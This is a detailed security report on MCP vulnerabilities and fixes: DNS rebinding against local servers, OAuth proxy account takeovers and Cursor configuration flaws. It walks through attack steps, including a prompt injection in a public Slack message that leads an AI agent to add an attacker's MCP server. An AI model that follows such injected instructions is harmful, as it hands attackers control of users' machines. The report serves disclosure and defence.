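Anthropic was also dealing with private reports about the Inspector in those months. Oligo's report of 18 April described an attack from a web page "with or without DNS rebinding", and DNS rebinding is the attack that the rule is meant to stop. A link between the Inspector flaw and the rule is therefore more likely than not, but only slightly. The maintainers haven't given the reports as a reason, the rule could be slightly older than Oligo's report, and DNS rebinding was a well-known danger to local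 servers long before MCP. The public disclosure in June almost certainly came too late to have caused the rule.

The rule didn't say which origins are valid or what a server should do with an invalid one. The November 2025 revision settled the second question by requiring a 403 response. A request with no Origin header doesn't trigger this requirement, which is sensible because desktop clients aren't browsers and normally don't send one. The specification still recommends but doesn't require listening only on localhost and authenticating connections.

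The Model Context Protocol changelog entry for this change mentions no disclosure, and there is no known link to one. The change made the rule easier to test, since a tester can send an invalid origin and check for a specific error.

### A protection that developers had to switch on

The change that ddworken proposed for the TypeScript SDK gave servers a list of allowed hosts and a list of allowed origins. In the tests on GitHub, a server that allows only `localhost:3000` rejects a request for `evil.com` with error 403 and also rejects a request without a Host header. If a developer configures both lists, a request must pass both checks.

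All of this was off by default. The SDK's new instructions urged anyone running a local server to turn it on, and gave backwards compatibility as the reason for the default. That concern was reasonable, because many existing servers ran under host names that the SDK couldn't know in advance, and a strict default would have cut off their users after a routine update. Tests reproduced by Morph (2025) show that the Python SDK had a similar setting by 17 June.

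With this default, a developer could install an official SDK, follow its basic example and end up with a server that violated a MUST requirement in the official specification. A reviewer of the Java version, ddworken's *Add support for DNS rebinding protections* (2025), raised this problem and wanted validation on from the start, even if it broke existing applications. The author saw "a pretty good argument" for that but preferred to do it in a separate change, in a unified way across all MCP software.

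Reviewers of the Java version also disagreed about the rule itself. One asked whether the Host check was necessary, since the specification mentions only Origin. Another, jgrandja, thought the specification named the wrong header. DNS rebinding changes the address behind a host name, so jgrandja argued that the server should check the host name, and added that legitimate requests can lack an Origin header. ddworken agreed that Host was the more important header for stopping this attack. The argument for checking Origin as well was that it adds a second layer of defense and stops cross-site request forgery, in which a page makes the browser send a request the user never intended. In reply, jgrandja said that the usual remedy for forgery is a token.

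Jgrandja seems right about DNS rebinding, and the maintainers of several SDKs later built their fixes around the Host header. But the Inspector case shows why Origin is worth checking too, since a page that addressed 127.0.0.1 directly would have passed a Host check. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), part of the July 2026 revision, repeats the Origin rule and the 403 response but still doesn't mention Host in this context.

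### The December 2025 advisories

On 2 December 2025, advisories for both SDKs classified the default itself as a vulnerability. CVE-2025-66414 covers the TypeScript SDK before version 1.24.0, and CVE-2025-66416 covers the Python SDK before version 1.23.0. GitLab's database rates each 8.1 out of 10 on version 3.1 of CVSS, the standard severity scale. OSV's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025) rates the TypeScript flaw 7.6 on version 4.0.

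A server was exposed only if it used HTTP, ran on localhost, had no authentication and hadn't turned the protection on. Servers using the stdio transport were unaffected because they don't listen for network connections. As the advisories note, running an HTTP server locally without authentication goes against MCP's best practices, but the Inspector case showed that developers readily do it.

In both SDKs, some developers have to do more than update. In Python, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66416* (2025), a server built with `FastMCP()`, the SDK's high-level interface, has the protection on if its host setting is `127.0.0.1` or `localhost`, so its developer only has to update. Developers who use the SDK's lower-level components have to configure the protection themselves. In TypeScript, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-66414* (2025), the helper function `createMcpExpressApp()` turns the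 protection on for localhost servers. Developers with their own set-up have to add `hostHeaderValidation()`, and they remain exposed if they only update.

The automatic protection also doesn't turn on for a server that listens on 0.0.0.0, meaning every network interface. A rebinding page can still reach that server, because it accepts connections from localhost too. The developer may have chosen that setting for a container or an office network without thinking of browsers.

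The earlier worry about compatibility was also justified. A test file on Glama describes a project whose server ran in containers and received requests under internal host names. After the Python update, the default list allowed only local names, so these requests would fail with error 421, and the project turned the protection off. That was probably the easiest fix, though adding the internal names to the list would have kept the protection on.

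The link between these advisories and the new defaults is documented, but the advisories are unusual because they disclosed something already public. Since the middle of the year, the TypeScript SDK's own instructions had included the fact that the protection was off. The advisories gave that choice a CVE number and a severity score so that automatic scanners would flag it. The maintainers haven't publicly explained why they changed the default in December, six months after a reviewer had asked for it. The earlier, optional protection is documented as a result of the specification's rule, and the Inspector flaw was probably also a cause.

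### The same gap in other SDKs and in WebSocket

During 2026, the other official SDKs got their fixes one at a time rather than in the unified change ddworken had hoped for, and the Python SDK needed another fix.

| SDK | Identifier | What was missing | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Java | GHSA-8jxr-pr72-r468 | Origin check | 1.0.0 |
| Go | CVE-2026-34742 | Protection on by default | 1.4.0 |
| Rust | CVE-2026-42559 | Host check | 1.4.0 |
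| Python (WebSocket) | CVE-2026-59950 | Host and Origin checks | 1.28.1 |
| Ruby | CVE-2026-63118 | Host and Origin checks | 0.23.0 |

GitHub's *GHSA-8jxr-pr72-r468* (2026) dates the Java advisory to 7 April 2026, more than ten months after ddworken offered the Java maintainers a fix. The advisory's text in Mondoo's *GHSA-8jxr-pr72-r468* describes the missing check as "in violation of the MCP specification". The Rust advisory, in Mondoo's *GHSA-89vp-x53w-74fx*, also refers to the specification's security guidance. In these cases, the rule already existed and was the standard for judging the code. The Ruby flaw became public on 30 July, two days after the July 2026 revision, according to DevGuard's *GHSA-rjr6-rcgv-9m7m* (2026).

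The Go maintainers chose a broader default than the Python and TypeScript maintainers had. If a connection comes in through localhost, the Host header must contain a local name, even if the server listens on 0.0.0.0. Developers don't have to change any code to enable the check, but those who run a reverse proxy on the same machine may have to turn it off, because the proxy may forward requests with a public name in the Host header.

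The Python SDK's second flaw, CVE-2026-59950, was in its WebSocket transport. WebSocket is a web standard for connections that stay open and carry data in both directions, starting with an HTTP handshake. The SDK had Host and Origin checks for its other web transports but did not apply them to this one, so the server accepted every handshake. GitLab dates the advisory to 16 July 2026.

A malicious page could connect directly to a local server over WebSocket, list its tools and call them, without DNS rebinding. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3483* (2026) explains that browsers include the Origin header when a page opens a WebSocket to another site but don't apply the same-origin rule to what the server sends back, so the server has to refuse unwanted connections itself. Some browsers ask the user before a public page connects to a local address, which helps only if the user declines.

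Few servers were exposed, because the WebSocket transport was never part of the MCP specification, the SDK's maintainers had already deprecated it, and developers had to build it into an application themselves. The fix, in version 1.28.1, is again opt-in. Developers can now supply the same security settings as for the other transports, but the SDK still does no validation by default, so updating alone does not protect a server. The link between the flaw and this fix is documented, and the specification had no WebSocket rule to change. Version 2 of the SDK removes the transport.

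## July to November 2025: account takeovers through servers that act as OAuth proxies

Many remote servers still ran their own login service, although the June 2025 rules no longer required it. In July and August, while the SDK maintainers were still deciding how to protect local servers, Obsidian Security reported to several well-known organizations that an attacker could take over a user's account through such a server with one click. The project's best-practices guide had described the basic attack since June, but it had only one sentence on how to stop it, and detailed rules did not follow until November.

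### Why companies put a proxy in front of their login service

With OAuth, developers traditionally register an application in advance with the service it will use and receive a client ID. This doesn't work for MCP, because a user may connect a client to a server that the client's developer has never heard of. MCP therefore relied on dynamic client registration, which "practically nobody" had implemented before MCP, according to the engineer Kenton Varda (quoted in Willison, 2025). Only 4% of the login services in Obsidian's test supported it. Open registration invites spam, phishing and attempts to overload the service, so companies have reasons to leave it off.

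The ban on token passthrough also stops a company from simply accepting its ordinary API tokens at the MCP server. The workaround that many companies chose, an MCP server standing between the client and the real login service, is known as an OAuth proxy. A login through a proxy works like this:

1. Before any user connects, the proxy's operator registers it by hand with the company's login service and receives one fixed client ID, say `mcp-proxy`.
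2. An MCP client registers with the proxy automatically. It receives its own client ID and supplies a redirect address, to which the proxy will later send the authorization code.
3. The client opens the user's browser at the proxy. The proxy sends the browser on to the login service under the ID `mcp-proxy`, along with a `state` value, a string that the login service returns unchanged. The proxy uses this value to keep track of which client started the login.
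4. The user logs in and approves. The login service sends the browser back to the proxy with a code, which the proxy exchanges for a token to the company's API.
5. The proxy generates a second code and sends the browser to the client's redirect address with it. The client exchanges this code for a token to the proxy.

The client then calls tools with its own token, and the proxy calls the API with the company's token. This complies with the ban on token passthrough, but every request reaches the login service under the name `mcp-proxy`, so the service can't distinguish one MCP client from another.

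### How a remembered approval helps an attacker

Many login services remember that a user has approved an application and skip the consent page next time. This is harmless for an ordinary application, but when MCP clients connect through a proxy, an approval for one client counts for all clients that use the proxy.

The attack targets a user who has already connected a legitimate client through the proxy. The attacker registers a malicious client with a redirect address on the attacker's own website, starts a login, and sends the user the link. If the user clicks it, the proxy forwards the browser to the login service, which recognizes both the user and `mcp-proxy` and skips the consent page. The browser returns to the proxy, which sends its own authorization code to the attacker's website. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can use the server's tools as the victim.

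PKCE doesn't help, because the attacker's client started the login and holds the matching verifier. Checking the token's audience doesn't help either, because the proxy issued the token for itself.

The remedy is for the proxy to show its own consent page before it forwards the browser to the login service. The victim would then see a request from an unfamiliar client and could refuse it. Obsidian Security found that some proxies showed a consent page without the client's name or the redirect address, so users had little to base a decision on.

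In one of Obsidian's two case studies, an unnamed company had no consent page. The login service treated the proxy as a trusted client and never asked users for approval, even the first time. The proxy also put the client's redirect address into the `state` value, where an attacker could replace it. An attacker therefore didn't have to register a client, and only needed to get a logged-in user to click a link to the login service with the attacker's address in the `state` value.

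This server also passed tokens through. The token it gave MCP clients contained the user's name and an access key for the company's API, so a thief could skip the MCP server and use the API directly. Obeying the June ban would have limited the thief to what the MCP server's tools allowed, though it would not have prevented the theft.

### When the attacker approves the request

A consent page on the proxy protects the victim only if the victim's browser has to pass through it. Obsidian Security found an attack that bypasses the page. The attacker starts a login with a malicious client and approves the client on the proxy's consent page. The proxy then redirects the attacker's browser to the company's login service, but the attacker stops the redirect, copies the address and sends it to the victim. When the victim clicks the link, their browser goes straight to the login service, which has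 stored an earlier approval of `mcp-proxy` and sends the browser back to the proxy. The proxy has a record that someone approved the malicious client, so it sends the code to the attacker.

The payments company Square had this flaw in its MCP server, which gave access to merchant data, transactions and payment functions. The server did show a consent page. Obsidian registered a test client, approved it, and captured the address of Square's login page. One click by a user who had already connected to the server then gave the researchers a token, which they used to reach merchant profiles, transaction history and bank account details.

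Someone else had already reported the problem to Square. The company's fix restricted the redirect addresses that a new client could register, which would stop an attacker from using their own website as the address. But clients that had registered before the fix kept their addresses, so the attack still worked through them. Obsidian reports that the affected companies fixed their flaws in late September.

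Restricting redirect addresses can still be a useful extra defence. Some servers accept only addresses on the user's own machine, those of known desktop applications, and a few approved websites. But an unknown web-based client then needs approval before it can connect, and MCP adopted dynamic registration so that clients could connect without it.

The more general fix is for the proxy to check that the same browser approves the request and finishes the login. When the user approves on the proxy's page, the proxy sets a cookie in that browser and links it to the `state` value. When a browser returns from the login service, the proxy checks that its cookie matches. In the attack above, only the attacker's browser has the cookie, so the proxy refuses to issue a code when the victim's browser returns. OAuth developers have long used this technique against cross-site request forgery.

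### Planting the cookie in the victim's browser

Such a cookie identifies a browser but not a person, because the user hasn't logged in to the proxy itself. If attackers can put their own cookie into the victim's browser, the check passes. Browsers normally let a subdomain set cookies for the whole site, so an attacker who controls a company's forgotten subdomain, or exploits a flaw to run a script on one of its subdomains, may be able to do this.

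Obsidian Security demonstrated this on the MCP server of the website builder Wix. The server's cookie expired after ten minutes, but Wix's login service kept the user's approval for longer. A page on a subdomain the attacker controlled could therefore set the attacker's cookie in the victim's browser and send the victim to the login address that the attacker had captured. The researchers assumed that a Wix subdomain was vulnerable and simulated its takeover on their own machine. This attack is harder than the one on Square because it requires a second flaw elsewhere on the company's site.

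The remedy is to begin the cookie's name with `__Host-`. Browsers accept a cookie with this prefix only from the exact host it belongs to, so a subdomain can't set one for another host.

### Cato's report on the SDK's defaults

Waizel, Aviv and colleagues (2025) at Cato Networks, a network security company, had examined the official SDK instead of particular servers. In *Two Vulnerabilities in Anthropic’s MCP SDK Enable OAuth Token Theft*, they criticized two defaults in the login code of version 1.10.1, apparently of the Python SDK. The registration, login and token endpoints accepted requests from web pages on any origin. A client could also register any redirect address, because the SDK didn't check the address's scheme or host.

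In the researchers' demonstration, a developer who is logged in to the company's MCP login service opens a malicious page. The page registers a client, starts a login and captures a token, which gave the researchers full access to the developer's repositories on the code-hosting service Bitbucket. They warn that an attacker could then insert malicious code into signed software updates, and compare the risk to the SolarWinds attack of 2020. This last step is hypothetical and would require a company whose systems automatically build, sign and publish whatever a developer's account submits.

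The any-origin setting was probably the less important of the two. An attacker can register a client from their own computer, so the setting mostly just makes the attack easier. Legitimate web-based clients also need some cross-origin access. Checking redirect addresses would stop the attack, but an SDK's developers can't know which clients each company wants to allow. The missing safeguard was again a consent page for each client.

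Cato reported its findings on 8 July 2025. According to Waizel and colleagues, Anthropic replied on 4 September that the findings matched the confused deputy problem already described in the specification, and that clearer guidance and better SDK defaults were coming.

The maintainers already knew about the problem. On 7 May, two months before Cato's report, pcarleton (2025), a member of the MCP project, had proposed a consent screen for the Python SDK. The SDK's example put a proxy in front of GitHub. Without such a screen, GitHub would skip its consent page for new clients, "creating a path for token leakage". The proposal cites the confused deputy section in a draft of the best-practices guide. On 5 September, the day after Anthropic's reply to Cato, another contributor labelled the proposal as needing more work.

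It isn't clear which defaults Anthropic meant or whether the maintainers changed them. The SDKs turned on protection against DNS rebinding in December 2025, but it doesn't affect consent or redirect addresses. There is no known link between Cato's report and a changed SDK default, and Cato advised developers to configure the allowed origins and redirect hosts themselves.

### The same flaw in FastMCP

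FastMCP is a popular Python library for building MCP servers, separate from the `FastMCP()` interface in the official SDK. It includes a ready-made OAuth proxy for login services that don't support dynamic registration, including those of GitHub, Google, Amazon and Microsoft. A server that used this proxy could have the flaw even if its developer hadn't written any login code.

GitHub's *FastMCP Auth Integration Allows for Confused Deputy Account Takeover* (2025), an advisory dated 29 October, describes the basic attack with Microsoft's Entra ID as the login service. The flaw affected all FastMCP versions before 2.13.0. GitHub rates it as high severity, though the advisory has no CVE number. Snyk's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy') Affecting fastmcp package* (2025) credits the report to Den Delimarsky, whose draft had led to MCP's June authorization rules. According to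 AI Engineer, which runs developer conferences, Delimarsky became a core maintainer of MCP, focusing on authorization and security.

FastMCP 2.13.0 added a consent screen. According to the release notes, the proxy also "now issues its own tokens", which suggests that earlier versions passed on the login service's tokens.

The consent screen didn't check which browser had approved the request, so FastMCP now had the same weakness as Square. GitHub's *Missing Consent Verification in OAuth Proxy Callback Facilitates Confused Deputy Vulnerabilities* (2026) disclosed this on 31 March 2026 as CVE-2026-27124. The reporter confirmed the attack only with GitHub's login service, but concluded from the source code that it would work with any service that skips consent for returning users. FastMCP 3.2.0 fixed the flaw. The advisory recommends a consent cookie or something similar and cites MCP's guide.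 The guide's November version had documented a solution four months before the disclosure, but FastMCP's users had remained exposed during that time.

A third flaw came from a FastMCP feature that let the proxy save a user's approval of a client and skip its own consent page on later visits. According to Aikido's *fastmcp is vulnerable to Confused Deputy* (2026), another website could trigger an approval that skipped this page in versions 3.2.0 to 3.2.4 by sending the user's browser to the proxy. Since version 3.3.0, the proxy shows the page again if the visit seems to come from another site. FastMCP now shows the page at every login by default, but developers can still choose to save approvals or turn the page off.

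A further fix came on 5 July 2026, when FastMCP 3.4.3 began restricting dynamically registered clients to the redirect addresses they had registered (FastMCP, 2026).

### What the November 2025 guide required

The June guide's one sentence on the subject required the user's consent for each new client. Square's server arguably complied, since it showed a consent page each time and someone approved it. The sentence didn't require the proxy to check that the person who approved was the person who later logged in.

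The guide for the November revision has rules against each of the attacks that Obsidian describes.

| Attack | Obsidian's example | Rule in the Model Context Protocol guide |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the proxy nor the login service asks for consent to a new client | An unnamed company | The proxy MUST keep a list of the clients each user has approved, and check it before forwarding the user |
| The attacker approves the client and the victim finishes the login | Square | The proxy MUST store the `state` value only after approval, and compare it with the returning browser's cookie or session |
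| The attacker plants a cookie | Wix, with a simulated subdomain takeover | Consent cookies MUST use the `__Host-` prefix and be tied to a particular client ID |

The consent page MUST also identify the client, the permissions it requests, and the redirect address. Other websites must not be able to embed the page, since they could trick users into clicking a hidden button. A `state` value works only once and should expire soon, such as after ten minutes.

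The guide also requires the redirect address in a login request to match the registered one exactly. FastMCP lets the port number vary for clients on the user's own machine. This departs from the guide's wording but seems reasonable, because a desktop program may get a different port each time it starts.

The maintainers may have added some of these details after November, as they did with the Origin rule. The consent cookie, at least, was in the guide by March 2026, when the second FastMCP advisory cited it.

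It is unclear whether the disclosures led to these rules. Obsidian Security writes that the November update addresses the risks it found, and the content of the update does address them. But Obsidian sent its reports to the companies that ran the servers, and it doesn't claim that its reports prompted the update. The Model Context Protocol changelog has one line on the new guidance and gives no reason or pull request for it. The evidence that Cato's report had an influence is somewhat stronger, because Anthropic promised clearer guidance in reply to it, though Cato's findings didn't include the problems with `state` values and cookies. Delimarsky's FastMCP report shows that a maintainer responsible for this part of MCP was dealing with the same attack a month before the release.

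These reports are therefore probably linked to the November rules, but the evidence doesn't identify any one report as the cause. With the later FastMCP fix, the guide influenced the software rather than the reverse.

Many developers still have to implement the rules themselves. Cloudflare, which hosts MCP servers, says developers must implement their own consent dialog if their servers use another company's login. Its documentation includes sample code using `__Host-` cookies, but a server without the dialog will have the original flaw.

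### Smaller permissions

Consent checks can fail, so a stolen token's permissions also matter. OAuth divides permissions into scopes, such as reading files or changing them. In the Square attack, the attacker received every permission the victim had granted to the MCP server.

The November revision added incremental scope consent through proposal SEP-835. A client can start with a token for a few harmless functions. If the user then asks for something that needs another scope, the server refuses the request and names the missing scope. The client asks the user to approve that scope, gets a new token and tries again. The Model Context Protocol guide recommends this approach under the heading of scope minimization. It warns against wildcard scopes such as `full-access`, and against publishing every scope a server has, because a client may request them all.

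Narrow scopes might also make some silent attacks visible to the victim. According to the second GitHub advisory on FastMCP, many login services skip consent only when an application requests the same scopes as before. An attacker who requested more than the victim had granted could therefore trigger a new consent page. But a proxy weakens this protection, because the login service probably combines the permissions a user has granted to all the clients behind the shared ID.

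The disadvantage is that users see more requests for approval and may stop reading them. However, the guide also says that users tend to decline a page with a long list of permissions. SEP-835 has no known link to a disclosure.

### Separating the two logins

URL-mode elicitation, also new in November, is an alternative to joining two logins together. Elicitation lets an MCP server ask the user for information through the client. In URL mode, the server supplies a web address for the user to open in a browser. A password typed there goes directly to the website, without passing through the client or the AI model.

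A server can use this to connect to another company's service. The user first logs in to the MCP server as usual. When a tool needs the user's calendar, for example, the server asks the user to open a page and authorize access there. The server keeps the resulting calendar token, and the client never receives it. This gives servers a standard way to ask for the separate token that the June rules require. Approval at the calendar service also doesn't release a new code to an MCP client, as it did in the proxy attacks.

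An attacker could still start such a request and send the address to someone else. If that person authorized access, the server might connect their calendar to the attacker's account. So the server has to check that the person who opens the page is the user who made the request, much as a proxy has to check the browser.

The changelog attributes URL mode to SEP-1036 and mentions no disclosure. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records a later simplification in which servers no longer send a notice when the user has finished in the browser, and clients find out by repeating the original request. This change came from the July 2026 redesign of how servers ask clients for information, and the changelog gives no security reason for it.

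### A client ID that its owner publishes

The other way to avoid the proxy problem is to offer a form of registration that companies are willing to support in their existing login services. In dynamic registration, a client describes itself, so an attacker's client can register under the name of a well-known product. The Model Context Protocol blog gives the example of a malicious client that appears on the consent page as Claude Desktop. Users may approve it because they trust the name.

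A client ID metadata document is a file that contains a client's name and redirect addresses. The file's web address, for instance `https://app.example.com/oauth/client-metadata.json`, is the client's ID. Under the Model Context Protocol proposal SEP-991, the authorization server fetches the file and MUST check that the ID inside it is the same address and that the file lists the redirect address in the login request. The server can keep a copy of the file, preferably for no more than 24 hours.

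Only someone who controls `app.example.com` can publish a file there. An attacker can publish one on another domain and still call the client Claude Desktop, but the consent page can show the domain next to the name. The login service also doesn't have to store a record for every client that asks, which removes one of the objections to open registration.

Anyone can read the file, so a malicious program already on the user's computer could still present a desktop application's ID as its own and wait for the code at the same local address. Fetching files from addresses that clients supply also exposes login services to server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server fetch an address inside a private network. For this reason, FastMCP, which accepts these files by default, refuses to fetch them from private addresses.

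Under the November revision, clients and authorization servers SHOULD support metadata documents and MAY support dynamic registration, which the June revision had recommended. The idea of metadata documents came from work on OAuth as a whole. Slides from the IETF, the internet standards body that maintains OAuth, list self-hosted services such as Mastodon and WordPress among the reasons for it, alongside MCP. The change has no known link to a particular disclosure, though the maintainers' concern about impersonation overlaps with what Obsidian reported.

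Obsidian Security expects metadata documents to let more companies connect MCP to their login services directly, without a proxy. When it published its findings, soon after the November release, only 3 of the 78 MCP authorization servers it tested supported the documents. That low count is better evidence of how quickly operators adopt a new method than of whether they will.

### The deprecation of dynamic registration

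In July 2026 the maintainers deprecated dynamic registration in favour of metadata documents. Developers of new software SHOULD NOT adopt dynamic registration, but clients can still use it with login services that don't support metadata documents. According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features* (2026), the maintainers can remove it no earlier than the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027. To avoid conflicts over redirect addresses, the July 2026 revision requires clients that still use dynamic registration to declare an application type.

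Open registration can also be abused for phishing. In *IETF's MCP DCR redirect urls as open redirectors*, a mailing-list discussion from December 2025, Aaron Parecki pointed to a warning about this in the existing OAuth security guide. An attacker registers a client whose redirect address is a phishing site, then sends a user a link that points to a trusted login service but contains a deliberate error. The service responds to the error by sending the browser to the phishing site, without the user having to approve anything.

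The changelog cites pull request 2858 for the deprecation and does not give a disclosure as the reason, so there is no known link between the two. The main objections, such as Parecki's from April 2025, came before the reports of account takeovers. The takeovers may have strengthened the case for deprecation, since attackers used open registration in most of them.

Deprecation doesn't make existing proxies safe. A proxy that accepts only metadata documents still uses one client ID at the company's login service, and an attacker can publish a metadata document too. If the proxy doesn't ask for consent, or doesn't check which browser the consent came from, the attacker can still gain access through the approval that the login service remembers.

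## July 2025 onward: how AI applications changed their approval of local servers

Remembered approvals let attackers into accounts through OAuth proxies, and could also let them run programs on users' own machines. In July 2025, two research teams privately told the makers of Cursor, an AI code editor, that it would start local MCP servers the user had never approved. Cursor changed its defaults within weeks. The MCP project was writing its own consent rules at about the same time, but they apply only when a user installs a server. Anthropic later declined to treat one of the same problems in its own coding tool, Claude Code, as a vulnerability.

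### What a user approves

A local server's entry in a configuration file contains a name, a command and usually some arguments. For example, an entry with the name `helper`, the command `node` and the argument `server.js` makes the application run the script `server.js` with Node, a program for running JavaScript. The name is only a label, and the command determines what runs.

Some entries are in a private file in the user's home folder, and others are in a file inside a project. Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to tools via MCP* advises teams to put the project file, `.mcp.json`, under version control so that everyone gets the same tools. One person's edit then reaches everyone else's machine the next time they update their copy of the project.

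An application can store a user's approval of a local server under the server's name alone or with its whole configuration entry. If it stores only the name, anyone who can edit the configuration file can later put a different command under that name. Storing the whole entry lets the application detect such a change and ask for approval again. However, the code can change while the entry stays the same. For example, someone can rewrite `server.js` without changing the command `node server.js`. Other entries use `npx`, which can download a package from a public registry and run it, so the package's publisher can change what the server does without anyone editing the configuration.

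### A changed command in Cursor

Cursor remembered only the name. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, written for the security company Check Point, describe how an attacker with write access to a shared project could use this:

1. The attacker adds a server with a harmless command, such as one that prints some text.
2. A colleague opens the project in Cursor, sees a prompt and approves the server.
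3. The attacker changes the command and keeps the name.
4. The colleague updates their copy or reopens the project, and Cursor runs the new command without a prompt.

In the researchers' demonstration, the new command gave them remote control of the victim's machine. It ran every time the victim opened the project, so closing Cursor would not end the attacker's access.

Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, now brings up a new prompt. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, but Cursor published an advisory about it and its fix, so the link between the disclosure and the new default is documented. Debian's *CVE-2025-54136* lists versions up to 1.2.4 as vulnerable. GCVE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025) titles the flaw "Cursor's Modification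 of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals".

### A server added by the AI agent

An attacker could exploit CVE-2025-54135 by getting Cursor's AI agent to read some text, without an earlier approval or write access to the victim's project. *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) demonstrates this with the messaging service Slack. The victim has connected Cursor to Slack through an ordinary MCP server. The attacker posts a message in a public channel, and the agent fetches it. The message contains instructions to the model (prompt injection) that lead the agent to "improve" the MCP configuration by adding a server.

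Cursor wrote the agent's edit to disk before asking the user to accept or reject it, and started any new server in the file at once. The attacker's command therefore ran even if the user rejected the edit.

The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-54135* (2025), describes a narrower problem, in which Cursor required approval before the agent edited an existing settings file of this kind but not before it created a new one. If so, the attack worked only in projects that didn't already have an MCP configuration file. Abu demonstrated the attack using the file in the user's home folder and writes that any new entry there ran without confirmation. The two accounts may describe different ways to get the same result.

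The sources also disagree about which version fixed the flaw. Abu writes that Cursor merged a patch on 8 July, the day after Aim Labs reported the flaw, and released it in version 1.3. MITRE's official record, which documents the link between the disclosure and the fix, lists every version below 1.3.9 as vulnerable. That record is safer to rely on, so a user who stopped updating at 1.3 may have remained exposed. SecurityWeek attributes the flaw to Cursor not requiring approval to create a sensitive file, and the fixed version presumably requires it.

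In its advisories, Cursor rated the severity of the agent attack 8.6 out of 10 and that of the changed command 7.2. The difference seems right, since far more people can post a message that an agent will read than can edit a company's source code. Tenable dates the public disclosures to 1 and 5 August and reports that nobody exploited either flaw before then.

Cursor's protection of its configuration files had another flaw, CVE-2025-59944. According to Geordie AI's *Technical Advisory*, versions up to 1.6.23 used a case-sensitive check to detect whether the agent was editing a sensitive file, but many computers ignore case in file names. An agent acting on injected text could therefore change a protected file by writing its path with different capitals. Cursor fixed this in version 1.7. Another flaw followed in November 2025, in the test version of Cursor's command-line tool. GCVE's *CVE-2025-64109*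 (2025) describes it as "Command Injection via Untrusted MCP Configuration".

### What SEP-1024 requires

On 22 July 2025, a week before Cursor released version 1.3, Den Delimarsky proposed consent rules for all MCP clients in SEP-1024. The proposal concerns one-click installation, in which a user clicks a link on a website or in a server's instructions and the application adds the server. The link contains the server's configuration, including the command to run. If the application runs that command without showing it to the user, an attacker can use a link to run any program on the user's machine.

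Under Delimarsky (2025), in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*, a client that supports one-click installation MUST first show a dialog with:

- the exact command, without truncation, and all its arguments
- a clear warning that running it may be dangerous
- a way to cancel

The user has to approve through a deliberate action, such as clicking a button, and the client MUST NOT continue without it. Without the rule against truncation, an attacker could begin a long command with something harmless and leave the rest outside the visible part of the dialog.

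SEP-1024 has no known link to the Cursor disclosures. Its stated motivation describes the danger in general terms and doesn't cite an incident. Both reports to Cursor came before the proposal, but they were still private. The proposal also names Visual Studio Code and Cursor as applications that already had consent dialogs, and Delimarsky is unlikely to have used Cursor as a good example if he was responding to those reports. The proposal's main effect was to ask other client makers to add such dialogs.

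SEP-1024 has Final status and is on the standards track, the category for changes to the standard itself. But it lists no reference implementation and doesn't change the messages that clients and servers exchange, and its abstract calls the requirements "a best practice". The consent rules appear in the project's best-practices guide, which is not part of the specification. A server can't detect whether the client showed a dialog before starting it, so the rules depend on client makers to follow them and on outsiders to notice violations.

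### The guide's section on local servers

Model Context Protocol's current best-practices guide has a section on compromised local servers, which the June 2025 version did not cover. It describes a harmful command in a client's configuration, harmful code in the server itself, and DNS rebinding against a server left running on the user's machine. Its mandatory consent rules closely match SEP-1024 and probably came from it. The section doesn't cite an incident as the reason it was added.

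The guide recommends more than the proposal does. Clients SHOULD highlight suspicious parts of a command, such as `sudo`, which runs a program with an administrator's powers. They SHOULD also warn the user if a command accesses sensitive places such as the folder for login keys. Servers meant for local use SHOULD use the stdio transport or restrict access to their HTTP address.

The guide's most useful recommendation is probably that clients SHOULD run local servers in a sandbox, a restricted environment with little access to files and the network, and let the user grant more access when a server needs it. A consent dialog shows the command but not the code it runs, so it does little to stop a malicious package with an ordinary name. A sandbox limits the damage even after the user has approved such a package. But many people install local servers to give an AI application access to their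 files and programs, and each exception weakens the sandbox. That may be why the guide recommends sandboxing but doesn't require it. In 2026, researchers and maintainers also disagreed about whether the SDKs themselves should restrict the commands they run.

Neither SEP-1024 nor the guide has a rule on changes after installation. Delimarsky says that existing servers keep working normally and that only new installations need consent. A client could therefore follow every requirement and still have both flaws that researchers found in Cursor, since neither attack involved an installation link. Server developers can also change a tool's description after the user has approved the server, and a prompt about the command would not reveal the change.

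### Trusting a folder

Consent dialogs for one-click installation, like the one Delimarsky says Visual Studio Code has, don't help a developer who downloads a project with a server already configured. Some applications address this with workspace trust, which asks whether the user trusts a folder before the application loads settings from it.

Since version 0.147.0, OpenAI's coding tool Codex CLI has asked users whether they trust a folder's contents the first time they open it, according to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI v0.147.0*. If the user declines, Codex ignores all of the project's Codex settings, including MCP servers. Vaughan presents this as a response to CVE-2025-61260, which let a malicious project make Codex treat a folder inside the project as the user's own settings folder and start the attacker's servers without a prompt. Vaughan isn't writing for OpenAI, so on this evidence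 the link is probable but not confirmed. Codex asks only once per folder, so the question helps with a stranger's project but not with one that turns malicious after the user has trusted it.

Claude Code shows a trust dialog for the folder and requires separate approval for each server in the project's `.mcp.json`. Several releases in 2026 closed ways to bypass these two checks. *Claude Code Changelog* (2026), an unofficial Japanese digest, reports that version 2.1.69, released on 5 March, fixed a bug that silently enabled all of a project's servers on the first run.

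A project could also include a settings file that listed its own servers as approved. Even listing a project's servers could then start them, because Claude Code's `claude mcp list` command connects to approved servers to check that they work, and connecting to a local server starts it. According to Anthropic, since version 2.1.196 the command ignores approvals that come with a project until the user has trusted the folder. Before version 2.1.207, Claude Code still accepted approvals from a personal settings file inside an untrusted folder if Git did not track that file. It now waits for the trust dialog in most such folders. These changes have no known link to a disclosure.

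Claude Code asks for approval of a project's servers only when somebody is there to answer. It loads them without asking in cloud sessions and when a script runs it without a conversation. An automated job that runs Claude Code on a stranger's contribution could therefore start a server the stranger chose. The person who sets up the job can prevent this by excluding the project's settings or by using `--strict-mcp-config`, which limits the session to servers named at the start. Claude Code also skips the prompt for MCP servers contained in a plugin, which start when the plugin is enabled.

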